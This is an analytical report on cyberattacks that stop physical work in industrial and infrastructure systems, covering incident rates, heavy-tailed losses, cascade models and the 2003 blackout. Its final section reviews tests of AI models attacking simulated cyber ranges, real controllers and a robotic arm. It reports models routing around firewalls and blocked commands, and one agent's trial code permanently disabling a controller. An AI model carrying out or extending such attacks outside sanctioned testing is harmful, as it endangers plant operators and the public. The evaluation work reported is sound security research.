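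Insurance claims show the same grouping. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort claims from 2020 to 2024 into one-off losses and losses with a shared cause. They traced more than 5,000 claims to just over 150 shared events, an average of more than 30 claims per event. Treating those claims as independent would greatly overstate the certainty of any rate calculated from them.

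Grouping also changes what a rate means in practice. The French refrigeration attack reached about 700 of 10,000 supermarkets, or 7 per cent. If such a campaign happened once in ten years (an invented frequency), each shop would face a risk of 0.7 per cent a year. A chain of 400 shops would average 2.8 stoppages a year, but it would have none for nine years and about 28 in a single night in the other. Spare refrigerated lorries for three shops, enough for the yearly average, would cover only about a tenth of the shops affected that night.

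Registers that count a campaign as one attack only partly avoid this problem, because separate attacks can still stem from the same war, criminal group or software flaw. If such links doubled the variance of the yearly counts, the interval around 57 would widen to roughly 36 to 78, and the p-value for the fall in ransomware would rise to about 0.09.

### Rare and very large losses

A count of attacks is a poor guide to their financial cost, because the attack that shut down Jaguar Land Rover and one that made a newspaper miss a single edition each count once. To estimate losses, analysts need a separate model of how loss size varies.

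Cyber losses appear to have a heavy tail, so extreme losses are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. The usual model is a power law, in which the chance of a loss larger than x is proportional to x^(−a). The exponent a is called the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail.

Henderson and colleagues tested whether events with many victims follow a power law. They could not observe each event's full economic loss, because insurance claims leave out costs below the deductible and above the policy limit. They used the number of victims instead, giving more weight to claims from years with fewer claims in their data. The four events from the period that caused losses of about $1 billion or more all ranked among the ten largest by this measure, so the substitute seems reasonable, if rough.

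The power law was statistically plausible, and an event ten times larger was five to seven times less likely. The paper calculates that an event 100 times larger than the largest of 2020–2024 would occur about once in 206 years and cost $100–250 billion. A rough check gives a similar answer. If an event as large as the largest in those five years occurs once every five years, two tenfold increases in size make it 25 to 49 times rarer, or once in 125 to 245 years.

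That fall in probability corresponds to a tail index of about 0.7 to 0.85. *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, a 2024 review, cites earlier estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. When the index is 1 or less, the mathematical average loss is infinite. If losses ten times as large are only about six times rarer, each larger band of losses adds more to the average than the band below it, and the sum grows without limit.

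Losses cannot exceed the size of the economy, so the true average is finite. But it depends heavily on the largest possible loss, which nobody has observed. The average of past years' losses can stay steady for a long time and then multiply after one event.

The 206-year estimate also goes far beyond its data. A power law that fits events from 2020 to 2024 may not hold for events 100 times as large, where governments would intervene or victims would run out. The estimate is also not specific to physical failures from intrusions. One of the four largest events was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an intrusion, and another, MOVEit, was mainly a theft of data.

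### Insurers' scenarios and their critics

Insurers use models to estimate losses larger than any on record. A modeller chooses an attack, the number of sites it reaches and the length of the outage, then works out the lost production and the losses at other companies. The modeller can choose a combination that has never happened and so isn't in any incident register.

The results can vary tenfold with different assumptions about recovery and disruption, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*. Henderson and colleagues describe a study that ran six extreme scenarios through a single economic model and obtained losses from $0.7 billion to $35 billion. Losses in some earlier scenarios, built with different methods, had reached 2 per cent of gross domestic product.

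Dragos' *2025 OT Security Financial Risk Report*, with modelling by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, covers industrial systems specifically. It estimates worldwide losses of $329.5 billion at the 1-in-250-year level, which has a 0.4 per cent chance of occurring in the next year. Business interruption accounts for $172.4 billion of that, according to a press release on Business Wire. For a more ordinary year, SecureWorld reports an estimate of up to $31.1 billion.

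According to Dragos, the modellers used ten years of breach and claims data and ran tens of thousands of simulations. The simulations reduce random error but add no new data. Ten years of data would have only about a 4 per cent chance of containing a 1-in-250-year loss, so the estimated size of that loss comes mostly from assumptions about the shape of the loss distribution's tail and how failures coincide. Dragos sells security for industrial systems, so it benefits from a large figure.

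Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher at the University of Kent, is the most persistent critic of such estimates. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) collects public estimates for 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998, defined as attacks that cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars and had many victims. He argues that two scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's of London extrapolate too far from too little data: a $3.5 trillion attack on the financial system, and a blackout in the north-eastern United States costing from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion.

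*Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, published in The Loop, gives Johansmeyer's running total for 1998–2024 as $326.4 billion, adjusted for inflation, or an average of $13.1 billion per event. The Dragos figure for one very bad year is slightly larger than all of those catastrophes combined. This is a reason to doubt the model, but it does not refute it. Johansmeyer leaves out large losses at single companies, which a model of industrial losses may include, and when losses are heavy-tailed, one event can exceed all earlier ones combined.

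His data are also weak. The 93 estimates for the 24 events come from 20 sources, many of them popular articles that list famous viruses, and ten events have only one distinct figure. He chose among conflicting estimates by judgement, and says so. The presentation *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026), which uses the same $800 million threshold, calls the figures for the early years debatable.

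*Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) argues that blackouts caused by cyberattacks have been milder and easier to repair than people feared, and that one affecting tens of millions of people is highly improbable. The Ukrainian cases support the first claim, since crews restored power within hours. The historical record alone can't establish the second, because even 27 years without such a blackout, from 1998 to 2024, would rule out only yearly risks above about 11 per cent, and only if the risk had stayed constant. A much lower estimate has to rest on how grids fail and how quickly engineers can restart them.

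## Recurring failure patterns and how failures spread

Some stoppages affect only one plant, while others spread and ground aircraft or empty filling stations. To learn why, analysts code past cases, labeling each from the same set of categories to find patterns, and build models in which one failure sets off others.

### Routes and impacts

Ginter and colleagues used to code each attack in the Waterfall register by the route through which it stopped physical work.

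| Route | Why the work stops | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised controls | The attack disables or misuses the computers that run the equipment | Ukrainian electricity companies, 2015 |
| Precautionary shutdown | Managers stop trusting the controls during an attack, even without evidence that it has reached them | Colonial Pipeline, 2021 |
| Dependence on business IT | Production needs an office system that the attack has disabled | Maersk's port terminals, 2017 |
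| Supply chain | A supplier cannot deliver, or too many customers stop buying | Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers, 2025 |

Past attacks split roughly 30, 30, 30 and 10 per cent across the table's four categories, in the order listed, so in about seven out of ten attacks physical work stopped without any known damage to the controls.

Each route needs a different defence. A stronger barrier between the office and plant networks keeps intruders away from the controls and may give managers the confidence to keep the plant running while the office network is down. But it doesn't help a company that cannot ship goods without its order system. United Natural Foods, an American wholesaler that serves 30,000 retailers, lost an estimated $400 million in sales after a 2025 attack disrupted its order processing and distribution.

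Some cases fit more than one route. The ransomware at Collins Aerospace seems to fit dependence on business IT because it disabled software that airports needed, but a second coder could reasonably classify it under supply chain because the software belonged to an outside firm.

The compilers stopped tracking the routes because 65 per cent of the public reports for 2025 lacked the detail to identify one. Some did not make clear whether the affected "operations" were factories or offices. The remaining reports cover about 20 attacks. If six of those had involved compromised controls, the true share could lie between about 12 and 54 per cent. The 20 may also be unrepresentative, since a company that shut down as a precaution has more reason to say so than one that lost control of its machines.

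ATT&CK for ICS is a public catalogue of methods for attacking industrial control systems, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Its impact categories mostly describe how an attack affects operators' ability to see and control the process. The catalogue distinguishes a temporary "denial" of view or control from a sustained "loss", which continues after the interference ends and may require someone to visit the equipment. Attackers can also manipulate view or control, as Stuxnet's creators did when they changed the speed of centrifuges while showing operators normal readings.

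Other categories cover loss of protection, loss of safety, loss of availability, damage to property, and lost productivity and revenue. A final category covers theft of operational information, which is not a physical consequence. One attack can fall into several categories, so their shares do not add up to 100 per cent. The Ukrainian companies lost view, control and availability on the same afternoon. Colonial's operators are not known to have lost view or control of the pipeline, so lost productivity and revenue is almost the only category that applies there.

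Makrakis and colleagues sort incidents by the weakness intruders used, the level of the plant's network they affected, the outcome and the possible countermeasures. They consider human error the main reason for most incidents. In their view, office IT staff and plant engineers train separately, and important parts of the system become black boxes to the people who operate it. Similarly, engineers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant did not know about a patch that would have stopped the worm.

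### Ten cases side by side

The table classifies ten cases from the earlier case reports. "Shared connection" means several functions, sites or organisations relied on one line, network or software service. "Recovery hampered" means the attack itself slowed the repair. "Unclear" means the public accounts do not settle the question.

| Case | Shared connection | View lost | Control lost | Manual fallback | Recovery hampered | Spread to another service |
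|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worcester airport, 1997 | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Maroochy sewage, 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Davis-Besse nuclear plant, 2003 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ukrainian electricity, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Unclear | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Enercon turbines, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
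| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Collins Aerospace, 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |
| French shop refrigeration, 2026 | No | Partly | Yes | Too late | Unclear | No |

Several of these labels are debatable. Enercon's turbines count as a partial loss of control because technicians could no longer control them remotely, although each turbine's own controller kept working. The French shops count as "No" under shared connection because no single line or service is known to have linked them, although they had similar equipment with similar weaknesses. Thirteen of the 60 cells are unclear, and four of those are for Jaguar Land Rover, one of the most expensive cases on record.

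In six of the ten cases, the attack made recovery harder. Recovery can take much longer when intruders destroy the software inside control devices, because many plants use devices that are no longer made and keep only enough spares for ordinary breakdowns. Ginter and colleagues warn that an attack on most of a plant's devices of one type could force an emergency redesign and stop production for weeks or months. The Polish wind and solar farms lost equipment this way in December 2025, but they could keep generating without it.

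All five cases that spread to another service began in a communications service, a business system or shared software. None of the four cases in which intruders commanded the plant's own controls is known to have spread, but nobody has traced the wider effects of the Ukrainian blackout. A reader might conclude that intrusions into shared services are the ones that cascade.

Selection bias could produce much of this pattern. An intrusion into a telephone system counts as a physical failure only if something physical stops elsewhere, so the table excludes telephone intrusions that did not spread, whereas an intrusion into sewage pumps counts as soon as sewage spills. This bias could fully account for Worcester, Enercon and Collins Aerospace. It matters less for Colonial and Jaguar Land Rover, whose own pipeline and factories stopped before anyone outside was affected.

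The table also cannot show whether manual fallback works, because plants where it worked rarely make the news. Suppose that intruders enter 2,000 plants and stop 60 of them, only ten of which had a manual fallback. If 1,000 of the 2,000 plants had one, the risk of being stopped was 1 per cent with a fallback and 5 per cent without. If only 200 had one, the risk was 5 per cent with a fallback and about 3 per cent without, and the fallback would appear to do harm. The records of the 60 stopped plants would be the same either way. The same problem applies to shared connections, which seven of the ten cases had, because nearly every modern plant has one.

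Comparing sites within a single attack avoids part of this problem, because the sites that kept working are also on record. In 2025 attackers twice flooded the Russian government's system for tracking animal products with traffic. According to Ginter and colleagues, some meat-packing plants switched to printed certificates and kept receiving meat. Others were too automated to go back to paper, and many plants stopped for several days. This suggests that a manual fallback helps, though the two groups may have differed in other ways and nobody has published how many plants were in each. The French refrigeration attack allows a similar comparison between the staffed blood plasma store and the unattended shop in Gradignan.

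### How often failures spread between services

Larger collections of infrastructure failures are better evidence of how often a failure spreads. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research institute, and Delft University of Technology analysed a daily updated database of serious disruptions reported by news media around the world. The database held more than 2,375 incidents when *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2009) was published. The enlarged version, *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010), drew on more than 4,500 events up to June 2009. Most of these were accidents, technical faults and the effects of weather, and only a small minority were intrusions.

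According to both papers, fewer sectors start cascades than many models had assumed, and there are hardly any reports of interdependencies, the two-way links that can bring a failure back to where it began.

In *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011), the same team reported that cascades were not rare, but followed a small number of one-way paths around energy and telecommunications. Most stopped quickly, so the image of falling dominoes was misleading. The paper argued that these findings weaken the case for more intrusive government oversight of infrastructure companies.

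An earlier study, *Identification of Sources of Failures and Their Propagation in Critical Infrastructures* (2006), supports the finding about telecommunications. It drew on 12 years of public failure reports and found that failures in communication and information technology spread to all the other infrastructures.

*Infrastructure interdependency analysis* (Bloomfield, Chozos and Nobles, 2009) uses about six years of TNO's data for Britain. Of 125 incidents, 19 spread to another infrastructure, or 15 per cent (95 per cent interval roughly 9 to 23 per cent). The paper also mentions a total of 203 incidents without explaining the difference. If 203 is the right denominator, the share is 9 per cent.

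Estimates of the share of incidents that spread can be too high or too low if they rely on news reports. Reporters are more likely to cover an incident that spreads, which raises the share. But they may also miss later effects, which lowers it. For example, a reporter who writes about a power cut may never learn that it closed a laundry and left a hospital without clean sheets.

*Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2015) summarises the media-report statistics as showing that failures rarely reach services four or five steps from the initial failure. However, they often reach several sectors at once, because so many services rely directly on electricity and telecommunications.

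A flood at a Rome telephone exchange in 2004 was typical. A pipe supplying the cooling plant burst, and the water stopped the backup generators from starting and damaged the batteries. Fiumicino airport closed check-in, ticketing and baggage services. Banks and post offices had delays, and the electricity distributor ACEA lost remote monitoring and control of its network. All of these were first-order effects of the exchange's failure. The Worcester outage followed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with one piece of telephone equipment serving the airport's tower, fire department and runway lights.

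Failures can form loops, though news reports seldom mention them. During the 2007 floods, water in parts of Hull cut off the electricity that drove the pumps, and the stopped pumps let in more water. The floods also led to precautionary shutdowns. When engineers feared that the dam at Ulley reservoir would collapse, the authorities turned off many essential services in the area below it. Colonial's managers shut down their pipeline as a similar precaution.

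Van Eeten and colleagues found no wide array of unknown dependencies, yet many of the infrastructure operators whom Bloomfield and colleagues consulted had been surprised by one. The level of detail may help explain the difference. A map of sectors would have shown that hospitals depend on computers, but not the less widely known fact that the records of several English hospitals were held in a data centre beside the Buncefield oil depot, which exploded in December 2005.

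Klaver and Luiijf, two members of the Dutch team, later described a greater danger in *Analyzing the Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructures*. They call cascades the effect that governments fear most and warn that infrastructures increasingly rely on hidden digital services, such as the time signals that electricity networks use. They also discuss common-cause failure, citing a Dutch government warning about a flaw in Citrix's widely used software. The team's 2010 paper used data only up to June 2009, so it cannot show how much such dependencies have grown since.

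The finding that most cascades stop quickly is also consistent with a few being very expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues expect costs and recovery times to rise faster than the number of infrastructures affected. If so, the few cascades that reach many services could account for much of the total loss, and a government might sensibly regulate for those alone.

These studies apply to intrusions mainly after the first service has failed, and less well when intruders attack several services together or obstruct repairs, as they did in Ukraine.

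### A branching model

A branching process is the simplest model of how a failure multiplies. Each failure directly causes λ further failures on average. (In the calculations on base rates, λ is instead a yearly rate.) The first failure causes λ others, these cause λ², and so on. The expected total, including the first failure, is 1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − λ) when λ is below 1.

If the number of direct consequences follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that the first failure causes no others is e^(−λ), and the standard deviation of the total number of failures is the square root of λ/(1 − λ)³. The table also includes these two results.

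| λ | Expected total failures | Chance that the first failure causes no others | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 82% | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 30 |

The expected total grows faster as λ rises. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 adds less than one failure, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds eight. At 0.9 the average is also a poor predictor of any single event, because four in ten first failures cause no others and an occasional one leads to dozens or hundreds. When λ reaches 1, the formula no longer applies, and a cascade can continue until nothing connected is left to fail.

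The British data give a rough value for λ. If 15 per cent of incidents spread, e^(−λ) is 0.85 and λ is about 0.16, which makes the expected total 1.2 infrastructures per incident. The expected number of failures four steps from the start is λ⁴, or less than one per thousand incidents. This agrees with the observation that cascades rarely get that far, but the check is weak because both figures come from news reports collected by the same Dutch researchers.

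Bloomfield and colleagues fitted two more elaborate versions of the model to the same incidents, one in which all incidents were equally likely to spread and one in which each had a hidden "size" that made it more or less likely to spread. The predicted frequency of cascades fell by a roughly constant factor with each additional infrastructure. They warn that such a model can only be as good as its data, and 19 cascades are very few from which to predict the largest ones.

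A constant λ is also unrealistic. According to *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures*, a series of failures weakens the system and makes further failures increasingly likely. A model that estimates λ from small cascades and keeps it fixed will therefore underestimate how often large ones occur.

Conditions outside the system also change λ. In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) combined records of power-line failures with American storm data. They found that bad weather significantly raises the rate of line failures and interacts with how they cascade.

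Averaging λ over different weather conditions understates the expected number of failures. Suppose λ is 0.2 on nine days out of ten and 0.9 on the tenth, which is stormy. The average λ is 0.27, for which the formula gives an expected total of 1.4 failures. But the average of the expected totals for the ten days is 2.1, because the stormy day has an expected total of ten. An intruder can also wait for a stormy day to attack, whereas the timing of storms does not depend on the state of the grid. The attacks on Polish energy sites came during snowstorms and low temperatures, although investigators have not established whether the intruders chose the date for that reason.

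Stergiopoulos and colleagues give each link its own likelihood instead of using one λ for all links. They multiply the likelihoods along a chain to get the chance that a failure reaches its end. For a chain of four links, each with a likelihood of one half, that chance is about 6 per cent. They then multiply the chance by the impact on the last service, using an expert rating of that impact from 1 to 9.

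Their model also includes time, which the branching process leaves out. Suppose a service suffers an impact of 9 after 48 hours without water. The impact after three hours would be 3 if it grows slowly, 4.5 if it grows linearly and about 5.5 if it grows rapidly. A hospital with a full tank on its roof would follow the slow pattern, and a repair within three hours would spare it most of the harm. Owners and operators estimate the likelihoods and impacts by judgement, which is a weakness because they may know little about services beyond their own customers.

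### Two networks that need each other

In 2010 the physicist Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues published an influential model of two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the communications network that controls it. In the model, a node works only if its partner in the other network works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network.

The model begins by removing some nodes of the first network at random. Other nodes that this cuts off from the main cluster also fail. The partners of all these nodes in the second network then fail, which cuts off more nodes there. The partners of those nodes in the first network fail in turn, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

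For networks with random links, let k be the average number of links per node, p the fraction of nodes that survive the initial damage, and P the fraction still working at the end. For a single network, P = p(1 − e^(−kP)), where the part in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the main cluster. With two coupled networks, both the node and its partner need such a link, so the part in brackets is squared and P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

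Coupling two networks changes how they collapse. A single network with four links per node shrinks gradually as nodes are lost, and its main cluster vanishes only after three-quarters of them have gone. A coupled pair of such networks collapses after the loss of about 39 per cent. Just before that point, 31 per cent of the nodes still work, and after slightly more damage none do. Networks in which a few nodes have very many links usually survive random damage well, but coupling makes them more vulnerable to it.

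The model explains how two services that each look robust could fail together without much warning. But it treats anything cut off from the main network as failed, and real grids don't always fail that way. Electricity flows along all available paths according to the physical properties of the lines. When one line fails, its current moves to others, and the line that overloads next may be far away. A grid can therefore collapse while every station is still connected to the rest. A town cut off from the main grid may also keep its lights on if it has its own generator, though the model would count it as failed.

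*Modelling interdependencies between the electricity and information infrastructures* (2008) describes blackout cascades in which power flows redistribute almost instantly and overloaded lines then fail with some probability. Failures can spread much more slowly between a grid and its computers, because the current keeps flowing when operators lose their screens.

*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017) compared a connectivity model with physics-based models of grids coupled to communications networks. The physics-based models led to very different conclusions. In those models, more coupling usually made the grid less vulnerable, and it did harm only in an extreme case where a communications failure immediately caused a grid failure. This makes sense if communications help operators relieve overloaded lines, a benefit the connectivity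 model leaves out.

Both results depend on how losing a connection affects the equipment. Enercon's turbines kept generating without their satellite link, so Buldyrev's rule would have been badly wrong for them. The rule is closer to correct for operations that cannot run without a remote computer, such as the Russian meat plants that could not go back to paper certificates.

### The 2003 North American blackout

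On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. A joint American and Canadian task force found no evidence of a malicious cause. The blackout is still a useful comparison for intrusions, because a computer failure left operators unaware of what was happening on their grid.

The failure began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio company that also owned the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. Shortly after 2:14 p.m., a software fault silenced the alarms in its control room. The computers that ran the alarm system failed within the next hour. FirstEnergy's IT staff worked on them but did not tell the operators that the alarms had stopped, so the operators took the silence to mean nothing was wrong.

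Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall, and each switched off. Their load moved to other lines, many of which then failed too. Neighbouring companies and customers phoned about problems, but the operators did not realise how serious they were. The regional organisation that should have provided a second check was having trouble with its own monitoring software.

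At about 4:06 p.m. another important line, between the Sammis and Star substations, switched off under the extra load. The cascade then spread too fast for people to respond and was essentially over by 4:13. The task force concluded that the operators could have prevented it by cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed. That would have blacked out many local customers, but far fewer than the 50 million people who lost power.

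The alarm fault did not cause the line failures, since contact with the trees would have shut those lines down anyway. Stergiopoulos and colleagues call this an escalating failure, in which a disruption in one infrastructure worsens an independent disruption in another. Classifying the blackout as a cascade from the computers to the grid would therefore overstate the software's role, but it would be equally wrong to leave the software out, because the operators had almost two hours in which better information could have changed the outcome.

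λ changed over the afternoon. During the first hour after trees began causing lines to fail, failures came slowly enough for people to intervene. After the Sammis–Star line failed, each failure overloaded several other lines, and λ was effectively above 1 until the affected part of the grid had broken up.

The blackout then spread to other services along the paths that the Dutch studies describe. Cleveland lost water pressure when its pumping stations lost electricity, and subway trains in New York stopped with passengers on board.

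An intruder who silenced the alarms on an ordinary day would probably achieve much less than the 2003 software fault did, because no lines would be failing for the operators to miss. The 2003 fault coincided with overgrown trees and a heavily loaded grid. The intruders in Ukraine did not need such a coincidence, because they opened the breakers themselves. But the transmission grid stayed up, so crews could reconnect customers to a live supply. After the 2003 blackout, engineers had to restart hundreds of generating units and rebuild the grid in stages, and some areas waited days for power.

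## Laboratory tests on industrial equipment, including tests of AI agents

In an experiment, researchers know the equipment, can repeat the attempt and see every failure, which most incident records don't allow. They can also learn that an attack is possible before any intruder has tried it.

### The Aurora generator test

In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tested whether digital commands alone could damage a large machine. They ran a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator on the laboratory's own grid and sent it malicious commands over a network. The generator shook, threw off parts, began to smoke and stopped. The test, known as Aurora, took about three minutes, including pauses for the engineers to check the damage. CNN broadcast a video of the test that September.

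Crews in Ukraine reset the breakers by hand, but they could not do that with a wrecked generator, and replacing one of the largest generators can take many months. A single success in the Aurora test was enough to show that such damage was possible, and that an outage might therefore last longer.

The test did not establish much else. The engineers knew the machine and already had access to it, so the test did not show how hard it would be for an intruder to reach one. Nobody on site tried to stop the attack. Some power engineers objected that suitable protective equipment would have prevented the damage. If so, the result applies only to generators without that equipment. No customers relied on the generator, so the test could not show how its loss would affect others.

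### Plans and simulated attacks

Tests of AI agents measure whether software can find and carry out an attack with little human help. In some tests the AI model only wrote a plan, in others it attacked a simulated network, and in very few it moved a real machine. News reports tend not to distinguish between these kinds of test.

In October 2026, Frenos, a company that sells security assessments for industrial networks, published results from a test of attack plans produced by ten unnamed AI models. According to Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, each model received a description of the target, the access it could start from, the available actions and the goal, and had to arrange the actions into a sequence. The researchers then used a simulator to check whether the plan would have reached the goal.

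Of six models from leading developers, three succeeded in 92.9, 91.9 and 89.5 per cent of their planning attempts. The other three succeeded in 31.9, 18.8 and 17.9 per cent, so the average for all six was about 57 per cent. Among the models that anyone can download, the best foreign one reached 36.2 per cent and the best American one 5.2 per cent. The Yeni Şafak headline *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* therefore describes three of the ten models.

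Of the 16,980 tests Frenos reported, 13,884 were individual decisions, 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan, and 576 were runs in the simulator. Yeni Şafak reported that the models sometimes left out necessary steps or assumed access they did not have. A person with experience of industrial plants might easily fill such a gap, but an agent working alone could get stuck.

Frenos also distinguished coverage, the share of attack routes on which a model succeeded at least once, from consistency, the share of attempts that succeeded. A model that tries each of ten routes ten times and succeeds once on each has 100 per cent coverage but only 10 per cent consistency. Coverage matters more than consistency when an attacker can retry unnoticed, but less when the first mistake sets off an alarm.

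The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models by having them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. Its industrial range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial systems.

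A month later, a newer version of the same model became the first to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The 95 per cent interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the April test also consisted of ten attempts, as on AISI's corporate range, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five. A real improvement is still more likely, because the newer version also completed the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3.

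The total of three successes does not show where the other seven attempts failed. The model may have got past the IT sections only three times and completed the industrial part each time, or it may have reached the industrial part in all ten attempts and failed there seven times. The difference matters to a plant owner because a better barrier between office and plant would help much more in the first case.

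Later AISI tests mostly concern office networks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best downloadable models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. It gave detailed results only for the corporate range, described results on other ranges as broadly consistent, and gave no separate score for Cooling Tower. AISI also cautioned that its progress chart cannot show whether a stalled model lacked a technical skill or lost track of a long task.

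In December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated research company with much stronger protections and no planted route for an attacker. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22 per cent.

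Zero Energy contains no industrial equipment, but it is relevant to Cooling Tower because office systems stopped the model in April. A setup error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The range had automated protection on its computers but no security team, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

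### Real controllers and a robotic arm

In research that the security company Forescout published around the start of September 2026, a researcher and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, adapted an existing attack on one controller to a similar physical controller from the same manufacturer and ran their own code on it. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in AI model fees.

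The researcher had to guide the agent out of dead ends, correct false leads and switch to a stronger model. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* wrote that the work had cost "just" that sum, but Forescout listed the expense among the limitations. Forescout also conceded that the same researcher could have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI, and without losing the controller.

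In a later session, the researcher asked for a more capable version of the attack, and one of the agent's trial programs accidentally disabled the controller for good. An attack on a working plant can therefore stop a process even if it fails to achieve what the attacker wanted, as the Triton malware did in Saudi Arabia. A test that records only whether the agent reached its goal would miss this damage.

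Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, linked the result to the controllers that water utilities use. But Forescout pointed out that the intruders who got into American water systems that summer didn't need such an elaborate technique. For now, the technique gives attackers another way to reach this equipment, but it is harder than the methods often available to them.

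The test is also listed in the OECD's incident monitor, as *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026). The entry's AI-generated summary mentions the human guidance and calls the damage accidental. An analyst who counted entries by title alone could mistake the destruction of a researcher's test device for an attack on industry.

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm, came closest to testing AI models on a whole plant. Its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, imitated a factory with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a supervisory system, a motor and a robotic arm. The network had separate office, intermediate and production zones. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), the firm used two advanced models, which it declined to name, and published its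 preliminary findings on 6 October 2026.

The models met all eight objectives the firm set. In one run, a model went from breaching the network's outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test, a model found and moved the robotic arm within minutes.

Help Net Security wrote that the operators gave the models only the boundaries of the network, whereas InfoCom mentions general guidance as well. Both agree that the models received no program code or engineering documents. The models needed human approval before any action with a physical effect, including moving the arm, and InfoCom adds that they also needed it before exploiting any weakness. Neither account reports how often the operators refused, so it is unclear whether they kept the models from damaging mistakes like the one at Forescout.

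One model found that a single gateway, a computer that passes data and commands between the supervisory system and the equipment, had open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every controller the model had identified. An intruder who captured the gateway could in principle command all of them and falsify the operators' screens at the same time. Stuxnet's creators did both at Natanz. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article, cautions that the model only inferred that it could falsify the screens. The model did take over a control-room display, but no real operator acted on false readings.

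Firewalls, the division of the network into zones and security software on individual computers delayed or blocked some actions and flagged others as unusual. One controller initially rejected a stop command. In one run, a setting that allowed only people at the machine to control it prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. In other cases, the models found another method or route. The published accounts do not report how many times each protection held, so a plant cannot use them to decide which one to buy first.

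PacketViper, a company that sells defences for industrial networks, reported the opposite result in a June 2026 press release, *Full Stack AMTD Contains Autonomous AI-Augmented Red Team Agents* (2026). It said its product had contained AI-assisted attacks in all four runs of a test with power, water, fuel and ventilation equipment. Isolating the attacking software took 4 minutes and 12 seconds on average, which would have been fast enough to interrupt Booz Allen's 16-minute run if the product had detected it early. But four runs are very few. Even if half of all such attacks got through, the product would stop all four about 6 per cent of the time. The company also chose the attackers, and no outside group appears to have repeated the test.

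### How far a success rate carries

The tests differ so much in what counted as success that their percentages cannot be ranked against each other.

| Test | What happened | Defences | Published attempts | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, 2007 | Real generator damaged | No active defenders | 1 | Government laboratory |
| Frenos, 2026 | Plans reached their goals in a simulator | None reported | 2,520 plans across ten models | Seller of industrial security assessments |
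| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Simulated industrial attack completed | None | 10 | Government institute |
| Forescout, 2026 | Real controller taken over, later destroyed | None reported | One controller | Seller of network security |
| Booz Allen, 2026 | Real robotic arm moved | Automated tools, no active defenders reported | Eight objectives, runs not given | Seller of cyber defence |
| PacketViper, 2026 | Attacks contained | The company's own product | 4 | Seller of the product tested |

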